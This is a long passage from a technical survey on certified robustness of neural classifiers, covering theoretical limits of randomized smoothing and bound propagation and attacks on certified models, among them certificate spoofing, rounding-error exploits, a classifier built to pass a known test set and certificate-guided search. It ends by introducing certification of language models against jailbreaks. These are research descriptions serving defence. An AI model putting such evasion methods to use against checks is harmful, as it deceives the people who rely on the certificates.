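With ε = 8/255 and a class that wins 99% of the votes, the noise level σ has to be 0.38 for a 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digit, 0.75 for a CIFAR-10 image and 5.2 for an ImageNet photograph. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the noise on the photograph is about five times the difference between black and white. A network could cut the noise to about 0.33 by averaging the pixels in blocks of 16 by 16, but that would leave a 14 by 14 pixel thumbnail that is still very noisy.

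Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other norms. In February 2020, three groups showed that changing the noise does not remove the factor of √d for ℓ∞.

The simplest argument comes from Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They considered noise drawn independently for each pixel from the same distribution, which can be any symmetric, continuous one with standard deviation σ. Suppose the base classifier looks only at the sum of all d pixel values. An attacker who adds ε to every pixel moves the sum by εd. The noise moves it by only about σ√d, because independent shifts mostly cancel. The attack therefore succeeds once ε exceeds a small multiple of σ/√d. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same asymmetry to explain why adversarial examples exist.

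Written out, the ℓ∞ radius can be no larger than

σ/(2√2 × √d) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

For vote shares of 99% and 1%, this limit is about 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves 2.3σ/√d, so no other noise of this kind could do much more than triple the radius. At 99.9%, the limit is about seven times the Gaussian radius. Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter limit, about 3.4 times the Gaussian radius, for the family that contains Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. Uniform noise between −b and b does far worse than Gaussian noise, with an ℓ∞ radius below 2b/d whatever the vote shares. On CIFAR-10 with b = 1, that is less than a sixth of one brightness step.

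*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) allows the noise to be dependent across pixels. Like Cohen and colleagues' theorem, it requires the guarantee to hold for every possible base classifier. The noisy copies of x and x + δ must then have nearly the same distribution for every allowed δ, since otherwise some base classifier could tell them apart and change its vote. An ℓ∞ ball contains many mutually perpendicular shifts of length close to ε√d, and the noise has to be wide in all of those directions. Adding up the directions with the Pythagorean theorem shows that the noise variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Blum and colleagues concluded that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do.

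The theorem fixes how fast the noise must grow with image size, but it constrains the noise only weakly at any one size. For an ImageNet photograph at 8/255 and a 50-point lead in the vote, it requires average noise of only about 0.6 per pixel, whereas Gaussian noise needs a σ of 18. A better distribution could in principle close part of that gap.

The most general result is in Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. It allows the noise distribution to change arbitrarily from one input to the next. It puts two conditions on the noise:

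- Any base classifier that gives a class at least a share 1/2 + s of the votes at one input must still give it a majority at every input within a distance ε.
- For any two inputs at least a distance 1 apart, there must be some base classifier whose vote shares at the two inputs differ by at least t.

If s is small enough relative to t, the certified radius ε can be at most a constant divided by √d for the ℓ∞ norm, where d is the input dimension, so the limit shrinks as images get larger. For the ℓ2 norm, the limit is a constant that doesn't depend on image size.

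Yang and colleagues call the second condition very mild, which is true for the ℓ2 norm, but it is stronger than it looks under the ℓ∞ norm. Two photographs that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are a distance 1 apart, so the condition requires noise faint enough for some classifier to tell them apart. An image classifier doesn't need to do that, because real classes differ across many pixels. Cohen and colleagues had also shown that an image with twice the height and width can tolerate twice the noise. Noise that grows with √d therefore doesn't always prevent accurate classification, and the theorems don't establish how recognizable photographs remain under it.

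So far, the guarantees have not scaled well to larger images. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, standard smoothing did about as well on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many input values. The ℓ∞ radius implied by that ℓ2 radius is therefore seven times smaller on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues also certified radii of similar size on both datasets for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

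All three theorems concern certificates that use only the vote shares, so there are ways around them. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that certifies larger radii by also using other statistics of the base classifier, but it takes 100 times as long. Yang's group also proved its result only for two classes and left open whether a method that reasons about many classes jointly could do better.

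Another approach is to smooth in fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the noise in a low-dimensional projection of the image, so an attacker can't use directions in which real images hardly vary. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and uses the results to prove an ℓ2 radius for the full image. Both aim for larger ℓ2 guarantees, so converting to ℓ∞ still divides the radius by √d, where d is the dimension of the full image.

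### The barrier for bounds on single neurons

Bound propagation gives small guarantees because its bounds are loose. In the two-neuron example from the section on bound propagation, the true maximum was 2, but no choice of lines for the separate neurons could prove a bound below 3. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a limit of this kind applies to every method that replaces each activation function, one at a time, with a convex region around its graph. For a ReLU whose input may have either sign, the tightest such region is a triangle. Fast-Lin, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method all use regions that contain this triangle, so none can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the triangles themselves. Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to methods that start from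 the dual problem, a reformulation in which every trial solution gives a valid bound.

They then measured how good a proof at this limit would be. The tightest version requires two linear programs for each hidden neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results on handwritten digits for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. An exact solver had up to an hour for each problem. Where it ran out of time, the table gives a range that must contain the true worst-case error.

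| Training | ℓ∞ limit | Clean error | Error under attack | True worst-case error | Best provable limit with triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.1% | 53.4% | 53.4% to 94.0% | 98.0% |
| On attacked inputs | 0.1 | 3.3% | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 4.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 39.2% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% |

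The provable bound on the error of the network trained on attacked inputs is loose. Its true error is at most 34.4%, but the best triangle bound only guarantees that it stays below 61.6%. Wong and Kolter's much faster method gave 71.3%, so using the best triangle bound closed less than half of the gap to the true error.

Training on the bound narrows this gap. The third network is about as accurate as the second, and its provable error bound is within three points of its true error. At the larger perturbation limit of 0.3, the bound is nearly exact, but the network is poor and misclassifies 39% of clean digits. Such a poor result is not inherent to the task, since larger networks trained with IBP certify 94% of the same digits at that limit.

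Salman and colleagues traced the loose bounds to three parts of the calculation. The method bounds each neuron's input separately, so it ignores the links between neurons in the same layer. Loose ranges in early layers make the ranges in later layers looser. And every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds more error.

The barrier applies only to methods that treat each activation as a function of one number. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by relaxing each ReLU as a function of all the values that feed into it, and its fast algorithm proved more than the best possible method subject to the barrier. Splitting neurons into cases or bounding several of them jointly also works but takes more computation. Salman and colleagues added that the barrier need not stop certified training, since training can adapt a network to a loose method. Their example was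 IBP, whose bounds are usually looser than any in the table.

### What intervals can and cannot prove

IBP's success raises the question of how far a network can adapt to interval arithmetic. Two theorems from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich seem to contradict each other on this.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function to within that tolerance. For every box of inputs, the range that IBP computes for this network is also within the tolerance of the function's true range. Interval arithmetic therefore does not prevent tight bounds in principle, if the network has the right form.

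Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that IBP has limits even for three points on a line. The points at −2 and 2 belong to the negative class, and the point at 0 belongs to the positive class. No ReLU network of any shape can classify them so that IBP certifies every radius below 1 around each point, where 1 is the radius at which the intervals around the points first touch.

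Such a network must give a positive score everywhere between −1 and 1 and a negative score just outside, so its score at both −1 and 1 is exactly 0. Mirman and colleagues showed that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two different inputs, IBP's range includes that output on some smaller interval strictly between them. Here that output is 0, so IBP fails to certify the middle point at some radius below 1.

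The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) classifies the three points correctly. As in the earlier absolute-value example, IBP's range for the sum of the two ReLUs is twice as wide as the true range, so it certifies the middle point only up to a radius of 0.5.

The two theorems are consistent because Baader and colleagues' theorem allows a different network for each radius. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, it guarantees a network that IBP can certify at that radius. The intervals around the points then have gaps of 0.02 between them, in which the score can change sign. A different network works for 0.999. Mirman and colleagues showed that no single network works for every radius below 1, the radius at which the intervals touch.

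Networks with one hidden layer have a stricter limit, even when there are gaps between the classes. Mirman and colleagues placed points two units apart on a line, with alternating classes. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, no one-hidden-layer ReLU network can have interval certificates of radius α at all of them. For α = 0.5, that is nine points. Such a network can classify the points robustly, but IBP cannot prove this for all of them. Each change of class needs new ReLUs to bend the function, and many of the old ones remain active further along the line. Their slopes cancel in the function, but IBP adds their absolute values, so the computed range widens with every bend.

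Mirman and colleagues offered their results to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on real images. The one-hidden-layer limit shows why depth matters. The three-point theorem explains less, because it concerns regions that touch, and images of different classes in the standard datasets seem to lie further apart than the usual ℓ∞ limits require. Baader and colleagues' theorem implies that a suitable network exists for images separated this way.

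Finding such a network is harder than proving that it exists. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extended the existence theorem to other activation functions and showed that there is no efficient general way to construct these networks, even if a more precise method replaces intervals. This is a worst-case result, like the NP-completeness of verification, so it does not rule out success on ordinary images. But it means that in practice the network has to come from training, which is not guaranteed to find it.

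### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

In experiments, training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, which is surprising if loose bounds weaken the networks trained on them. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) documents this on handwritten digits. On a network with ordinary training, tighter relaxations such as CROWN certify more images than IBP. But when each method is used to train its own network and then certify it, IBP often certifies more. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that the IBP-trained networks also have higher clean accuracy.

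Tight relaxations are hard to train with because gradient descent needs a loss that varies smoothly. It calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Tight relaxations produce losses with sudden jumps and kinks, and these losses are so sensitive to small changes in the weights that they probably have many local minima where training can get stuck.

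CROWN's rule for the lower line can make the bound jump. The line's slope switches from 0 to 1 once the upper limit u on the ReLU's input y is as far from zero as the lower limit l. Suppose l = −1 and the neuron counts positively toward the margin. If u is 0.99, the lower line is flat and the neuron contributes at least 0. If a tiny change in the weights raises u to 1.01, the lower line becomes y and the guaranteed contribution drops to −1. The gradient before the change does not reflect this drop. IBP's lower limit for the neuron is 0 in both cases.

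One remedy, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over many copies of the weights, each with a little random noise added. In the example, some copies have u just below 1 and others just above it, so the average loss falls gradually from 0 to −1 as u rises, and gradient descent can follow it. Smoothing makes it possible to train with tight relaxations, though the averaging takes extra computation.

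SABR and MTL-IBP use another remedy, which keeps the interval bounds but makes them deliberately unsound during training. This has made more progress in practice so far, and in 2026 Kaulen and colleagues still found that IBP-based training performed best. The main difficulty for bound methods is therefore finding a training loss that is both tight and easy to minimize, which a tighter proof alone will not provide.

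### Does accuracy conflict with robustness?

The remaining explanation is that the task doesn't allow larger guarantees. Many researchers have believed that a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust. Mangal and colleagues trace this belief to several papers from 2018 and 2019, including one by Tsipras and colleagues that proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple model of data. In that model, each input has one moderately reliable feature and many weak ones. The weak features together identify the class almost perfectly, but a small perturbation can reverse all of them. A classifier therefore has to ignore the weak features to be robust, which makes it less accurate.

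Such a conflict depends on whether the classes overlap. Suppose a classifier must separate two equally common classes using a single measurement. Class A takes values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and class B takes values spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.8. Between 0.8 and 1 the two are indistinguishable, so the best possible accuracy is 90%, with a boundary at 0.9. If an attacker can shift the measurement by r, every input within r of the boundary becomes vulnerable, and the best possible robust accuracy falls to 90% − r. At r = 0.1 it is 80%, regardless of the training method or the amount of data.

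If class B instead runs from 1.2 to 2.2, a boundary at 1.1 classifies everything correctly, and an attacker who shifts the measurement by less than 0.1 can't change any answer. Accuracy and robustness don't conflict until the attacker's maximum shift r exceeds half the distance between the classes.

Mangal and colleagues argue that image classification resembles the second case. They object that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model overlap, so two nearly identical inputs can have different correct labels. Because an adversarial example is supposed to cause a mistake, it is unclear what a robust classifier should do when the correct label itself keeps changing between neighboring inputs. They prefer to assume that inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart. They cite a 2020 study by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (not the group that studied smoothing noise), which found that the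 standard image datasets meet this condition.

That evidence counts strongly against class overlap as the reason for low certified accuracy at the usual perturbation limits. However, a larger sample from the same source could contain pairs from different classes that lie closer together. A large enough perturbation can also turn an image into a real example of another class, so the argument is convincing at 2/255 or 8/255 but weaker at the largest ℓ2 radii in the smoothing tables.

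### From an ideal classifier to a trained one

If classes are separated, there is an accurate and robust classifier that can also be certified with little computation. Mangal and colleagues report a theorem by Leino (2023) showing that, for any data whose classes are at least 2ε apart, some function classifies everything correctly and has a certified radius equal to the exact distance to the decision boundary at every point. This radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, and it is exact because the function's slope is as steep as that constant allows everywhere.

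In the one-measurement example with the gap, 1.1 − x is such a function. Its slope has size 1 everywhere, and its value at x = 0.9 is 0.2, the input's distance from the boundary. Brau and colleagues call networks designed to imitate this property signed distance classifiers.

In more dimensions, the ideal function can be much more complicated than the boundary it describes. Suppose an input has two coordinates, x and y, and the answer is "cat" when both are below zero and "dog" otherwise. The larger of x and y gives exactly this boundary with two linear pieces, and its Lipschitz constant is 1, so its value is a valid certificate. At the point (1, 1), it certifies a radius of 1, but the nearest "cat" is at the corner, 1.41 away. Adding a third piece, (x + y)/√2, gives the right radius at that point but still too small a radius in the directions on either side. The contours of the true distance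 curve around the corner, so a network made of linear pieces can only approach it by adding more of them. Leino's paper makes the general point that a piecewise linear network needs more capacity to be tightly certifiable than it needs just to be robust.

Mangal and colleagues name training dynamics and the estimation of Lipschitz constants as further practical obstacles. They also cite studies in which Schmidt, Bubeck and others found that robust models need more capacity. Lipschitz-limited networks are especially hard to enlarge. Shortcut connections between layers make very deep ordinary networks trainable, but these connections have loose Lipschitz bounds unless the branch beside the shortcut is linear, and a linear branch can represent fewer functions.

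In 2023, Mangal and colleagues expected Lipschitz-based training to keep closing the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy. The small gain from LipNeXt's last doubling in size suggests that larger models alone won't be enough to close it.

Data may be the tighter constraint. Leino's theorem describes a function that fits the whole distribution of images, but training uses only a sample to estimate where the boundary runs between the examples. Certified accuracy requires that estimate to be right throughout a ball around each test image, while ordinary accuracy requires it only at the image itself. LipNeXt's robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 and the gains from generated training images are consistent with a shortage of data. Nobody has shown how many images it would take to train a classifier close to the ideal, or that gradient descent would find one with that many.

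## Can a certified model still be fooled?

Attackers have fooled certified models in several ways, none of which refutes the theorems behind the certificates. If a model classifies an unaltered input correctly and has a valid certificate for it, no perturbation within the certified radius can change the answer. Attackers have used larger perturbations, changes whose size the norm measures poorly, and small changes that alter what an image shows. They have also exploited rounding errors that can make a computed certificate false, a problem researchers know how to fix. Most of the other failures come from the choice of threat model, so a tighter proof would not remove them.

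### Certificates for wrong answers

The operator of an image classifier usually can't tell whether someone has altered an incoming picture, so the system certifies its answer for whatever picture it receives. If an attacker has altered a picture of a panda so that it lies deep inside the region the model labels "gibbon", the system can answer "gibbon" and attach a valid certificate with a large radius. This attack is called certificate spoofing.

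*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which can fool certified models. Ordinary attacks keep the norm of the perturbation small, but the Shadow Attack allows a large norm and keeps the change inconspicuous by penalizing sharp differences between neighboring pixels, large average shifts in any color, and changes that differ between red, green and blue. The perturbation therefore mostly lightens or darkens smooth areas of the picture. Against a smoothed classifier, the attack looks for a perturbation that makes one wrong class win on 400 noisy copies at once. The vote then strongly favors that class, which gives the wrong answer a large certified radius.

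"Breaking Certified Defenses" (Ghiasi et al., 2020) tested its attack on Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers. The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier did not abstain. The table compares the average certified radii of the adversarial and natural images.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
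| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers on attacked images had larger certified radii than the right answers, so an operator who distrusted small radii would have trusted the attacked images more. On ImageNet, this was true only at the lowest noise level, and the difference was slight. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image to save computing, which may have made the radii smaller.

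The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which certify against ℓ∞ changes. With certificates covering changes of up to 8/255, the larger networks certified a wrong answer on 33% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and a correct answer on only 29% of unaltered ones.

Shadow Attack perturbations are large, with an ℓ2 norm of around 13 in two published ImageNet examples. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller ones in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of an image that most influence the classifier and uses a segmentation model to make the changed regions follow the outlines of objects. They tested it with ℓ2 budgets from 2 to 10 on 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each model and noise level.

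At σ = 0.25, GhostCert fooled an ensemble of three smoothed networks on nearly every image, while the Shadow Attack leveled off at about 40%. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong class, GhostCert succeeded on more than 80% of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. DensePure, which cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it, was the hardest to fool. GhostCert's success rate against it at σ = 0.25 ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the budget. In one example, a photograph had a certified radius of 0.40, and a perturbation of norm 4 changed its label to a wrong one with a certified radius of 1.23.

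GhostCert was weaker at high noise, and at σ = 1.0 its spoofed radii against the ensemble were smaller than those of the original images. Some failed attacks still did damage by making the model abstain. With a budget of 2 and σ = 0.5, attacks aimed at a particular class made a single smoothed network abstain on 84% of images. When Vo and colleagues asked people to compare the two attacks' pictures, 58% to 74% of the choices favored GhostCert's as more natural, but this does not establish that people would overlook the changes.

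None of this contradicts the certificate on the original image. Suppose the original and altered images have different answers, with certified radii R and R′. Their certified regions can't overlap, because an image in both would have two answers, so the two images must be at least R + R′ apart. In the example, R + R′ is 1.63, and the perturbation had a norm of 4. Even GhostCert's smallest budget, 2, exceeds the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify, which is about 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

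A certificate on an incoming picture shows only that if an attacker changed the picture by less than the certified radius, the system would have given the same answer to the original. The operator has to learn from another source how large a change the attacker could have made and whether the original answer was right. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the true label while the system is running, and write that "no current paradigm comes close".

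### Changes that the norm measures badly

A certificate for one norm gives a much weaker guarantee in another. For an input with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d, which limits smoothing on large images. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε covers ℓ2 changes only up to ε, because an attacker can make the whole ℓ2 change in a single value.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 color values, so √d ≈ 55. One network might have an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255, or about 0.031, and another an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5. If an attacker adds 0.1 to one color value of one pixel, the perturbation measures 0.1 in both norms, so only the ℓ2 certificate covers it. If the attacker instead adds 0.02 to every value, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.02 and the ℓ2 norm is 1.1, so only the ℓ∞ certificate covers it. By itself, the ℓ2 certificate guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.009, and the ℓ∞ certificate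 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031.

Certified radii are generally too small to cover even slight rotations and shifts. Suppose a 224-by-224 color image is black on the left and white on the right. Shifting it sideways by one pixel turns a column of 224 pixels from black to white, or the reverse. Across three color channels, 672 values change by the full range, giving an ℓ2 norm of about 26 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Rotating the image one degree about its center changes roughly as many pixels. A person would hardly notice either change, but the ℓ2 norm of each is about fifty times a certified radius of 0.5. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

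The theorem covers only the changes in its threat model, but researchers can define other threat models. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) mentions two alternatives to the ordinary norms. One is the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far brightness has to move across the picture, so a small shift counts as a small change. The other uses metrics meant to match human perception. Each alternative extends the guarantee to one more family of changes, which researchers must define before they can certify a model against it.

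### Small changes that alter the true answer

A certificate is useful only if every picture within the radius belongs to the same class as the original. If some of them don't, the certificate guarantees that the model gets them wrong.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use two simple models to show that a robust classifier can still be wrong. A classifier that answers "3" for every picture is perfectly robust but useless. The second model turns each pixel of a handwritten digit black or white before classifying it. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so almost no ℓ∞ change below 0.5 affects what the network receives. But an attacker can draw gray strokes of brightness 0.45 that turn a "1" into a "4" to any human reader. The preprocessing erases the strokes, so the network still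 answers "1".

A model is excessively invariant when its answer stays the same though it should change. To find cases in real models, Jacobsen and colleagues took a digit, searched for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and rescalings, and altered the original to look more like it. They limited how many pixels could change in one set of images, and how much any single pixel could change (the ℓ∞ norm) in another. Forty people then labeled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits.

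This first study gave mixed evidence that robustness made networks agree less with people. On pictures where changing a few pixels made people see a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 54% of the time, and a network designed to resist such changes agreed 38% of the time. Under the ℓ∞ limit, both networks failed on every picture, so there was no sign that robustness had made matters worse.

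A larger study by the same researchers gave clearer results. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the human labelers agreed on a new label. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21 of 100 digits. An undefended network gave the new label for a third of the successful pictures, and a network trained on attacks of that size gave it for none. At a limit of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37 digits, and 88% of the 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand in an image editor were successful.

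They then tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4. The network gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, but it agreed with the labels people gave those digits only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits the agreement was 12%, about what random guessing would give. The network's answers had stayed stable, as expected from the proof, and were wrong where the alterations had changed the digit people saw.

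A certificate guarantees only that no perturbation within the radius changes the model's answer. Here an attacker can stay within the radius and still make that answer wrong, by altering the image so that the correct answer changes. A defender can fairly reply that 0.4 was a bad choice of limit, since it lets every pixel move 40% of the way from black to white.

This problem has not yet arisen for natural images because their certified radii are small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19, far above any radius that today's methods certify. The gap is smaller for ℓ∞ changes. They cite work showing that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10 and that changes of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, while the larger of the usual benchmark limits is 8/255. Images with small objects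 are most vulnerable because a small perturbation can cover the object.

The digits also weaken an argument that Mangal and colleagues made for expecting robust and accurate classifiers. They relied on evidence that images of different classes in the standard datasets lie far apart. But MNIST contains only centered, straightened digits and mostly lacks the ambiguous shapes between a "3" and a "5", so a network can be certifiably robust across those shapes and still score well on the test set. Classes that are far apart in a dataset can be much closer together in the judgment of the people the model is supposed to imitate.

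Choosing smaller limits reduces the problem. Tramèr and colleagues also found that training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, though networks trained for large limits still did worse than an undefended one. A complete fix would need a distance measure that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. With such a measure, one labeled example per class would be enough to classify every picture by its nearest example, so the classification task would already be solved.

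### Rounding errors

The theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers usually run networks on numbers with about seven significant digits and round after every operation. The rounding errors can break even the basic guarantee, so a correctly classified, certified image can have an adversarial example inside its certified radius.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, demonstrated it on MIPVerify, a complete verifier. Their attack has three steps:

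1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just declares the prediction robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed perturbation that brings the margin closest to zero.
3. Add random changes of about two ten-millionths to that picture until rounding errors tip the answer.

Researchers tested 32 images from each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five standard programs for running a network's convolutions on processors and graphics cards. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and program, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. A fast program for graphics cards, which had the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

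These false certificates were for images that the attackers had adjusted to sit at the edge of robustness. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) extends the attack to certificates for actual test images. Incomplete verifiers are harder to exploit because their loose bounds leave a margin. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard fooled CROWN by building a network with its sensitivity hidden in score differences of about one ten-millionth. This kind of attack matters when a buyer verifies a network from a supplier who may be dishonest.

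Voráček and Hein found a more basic problem in randomized smoothing. In their simplest example, the classifier takes one number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and answers "1" if the result exactly equals the original number. With exact arithmetic the answer would always be "1", but on a computer it depends on how the last digits are rounded. Numbers made by adding noise to 210/255 passed the test in all 100,000 trials, so smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified the answer "1" within a radius of 1.26. Numbers made by adding noise to 0 passed only 46% of the time, so the smoothed answer at 0 is "0". The certificate is therefore false, because 0 is only 0.82 away from 210/255.

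Cohen and colleagues' theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two inputs. Rounding destroys this overlap by leaving traces of the starting value in the last digits. For most brightness levels, at least 1% of the noisy versions could never have come from a certain other level at most 2/255 away. That is negligible for one pixel, but if it applies to half the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is about 0.99^1536, or two in ten million. A classifier that reads those traces can give different answers for the two images.

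With this trick, Voráček and Hein built a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes. Smoothing certifies it as 100% accurate at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, yet every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Building the classifier requires having the test images in advance, which a company could if a regulator used a known test set. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them.

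Their repair rounds each noisy image to a fixed grid of brightness levels and uses random integers to draw the rounded values directly, so the noise contains no trace of the starting value. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 for the usual procedure. On 500 test images with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 60.0%, compared with 60.2% for the usual procedure. The outputs of ordinary networks apparently don't depend on the last digits of their inputs, so the published smoothing results are probably close to right. For the one-number classifier, the repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of 0.6.

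Methods that compute bounds can avoid false certificates from rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, or by using networks whose numbers lie on a coarse grid. Jia and Rinard warn against claiming a slightly smaller radius instead, such as 0.09999 after verifying 0.1, because nothing limits the error to that size. Accounting for rounding can eliminate many certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding, could certify almost nothing on four of five test networks in single precision. Many other verifiers still assume exact arithmetic. Lipschitz-limited networks are less affected because their layers don't magnify small errors, but rounding means they are no longer strictly Lipschitz, so their certified radii need an allowance for rounding error.

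### Certificates as a guide for attackers

An attacker can use certified radii to narrow the search for adversarial examples. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds an attack on this idea. At each picture it visits, the attack obtains the certified radius and jumps just beyond it, since no picture within that radius can have a different answer. Once it reaches a misclassified picture, it can use the certified radius there to move back toward the original and keep the wrong answer. If that picture is 2.0 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.6, the attacker can move back almost 0.6, which shrinks the perturbation to just over 1.4. The attacker can then repeat the step from the new picture.

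The table compares this attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many small steps in the most damaging direction. Both attacks targeted smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5.

| Dataset | Attack | Images fooled | Median ℓ2 norm | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Guided by certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | Guided by certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 |
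| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 |

On CIFAR-10 the guided attack was faster and its perturbations were about a tenth smaller. The ImageNet figures probably overstate its advantage, because the medians include only successful attacks and the guided attack failed on more images, perhaps the harder ones.

Cullen and colleagues' attack uses a model's certificates to guide its search for adversarial examples. Every perturbation it found lay outside the certified radius of the original image, and on CIFAR-10 the typical one was 56% longer than that radius. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack compromises no individual certificate, but they call the security that certificates provide "illusory" when the attacker knows them. That word is too strong for an attacker confined to the radius, who gains nothing from knowing the certificates. They do help an attacker who can exceed the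 radius find adversarial examples faster and with less visible changes.

They recommend releasing only the predicted class. Hiding only the radius would not be enough for a smoothed classifier, because anyone who has the vote shares and σ can calculate it, and the attack still beat its rivals when σ was only an estimate. Secrecy can't stop an attacker who has a copy of the model and can compute the certificates directly, which is the case certified defenses are designed for. It would make attacks harder for outsiders, who would first have to train an imitation of the model, but it would also leave honest users unable to tell which answers are certified.

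## Can language models be certified?

Researchers have certified language models with up to about eight billion parameters, but mainly on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as classifying texts or network traffic. Most certification work on chatbots tries to stop jailbreaks, prompts written to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. These guarantees cover only whether the system refuses. They also depend on another program's judgment of what is harmful, and some rest on an assumption about the attack.

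### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can't shift a token by 0.007 as they can a pixel value, so the norms and Gaussian noise that work for images have no direct equivalent for text. Certificates for text usually count edits instead. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

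A single edit, such as deleting "not" from "I would not recommend this hotel", can reverse the meaning of a text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) concedes that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning.

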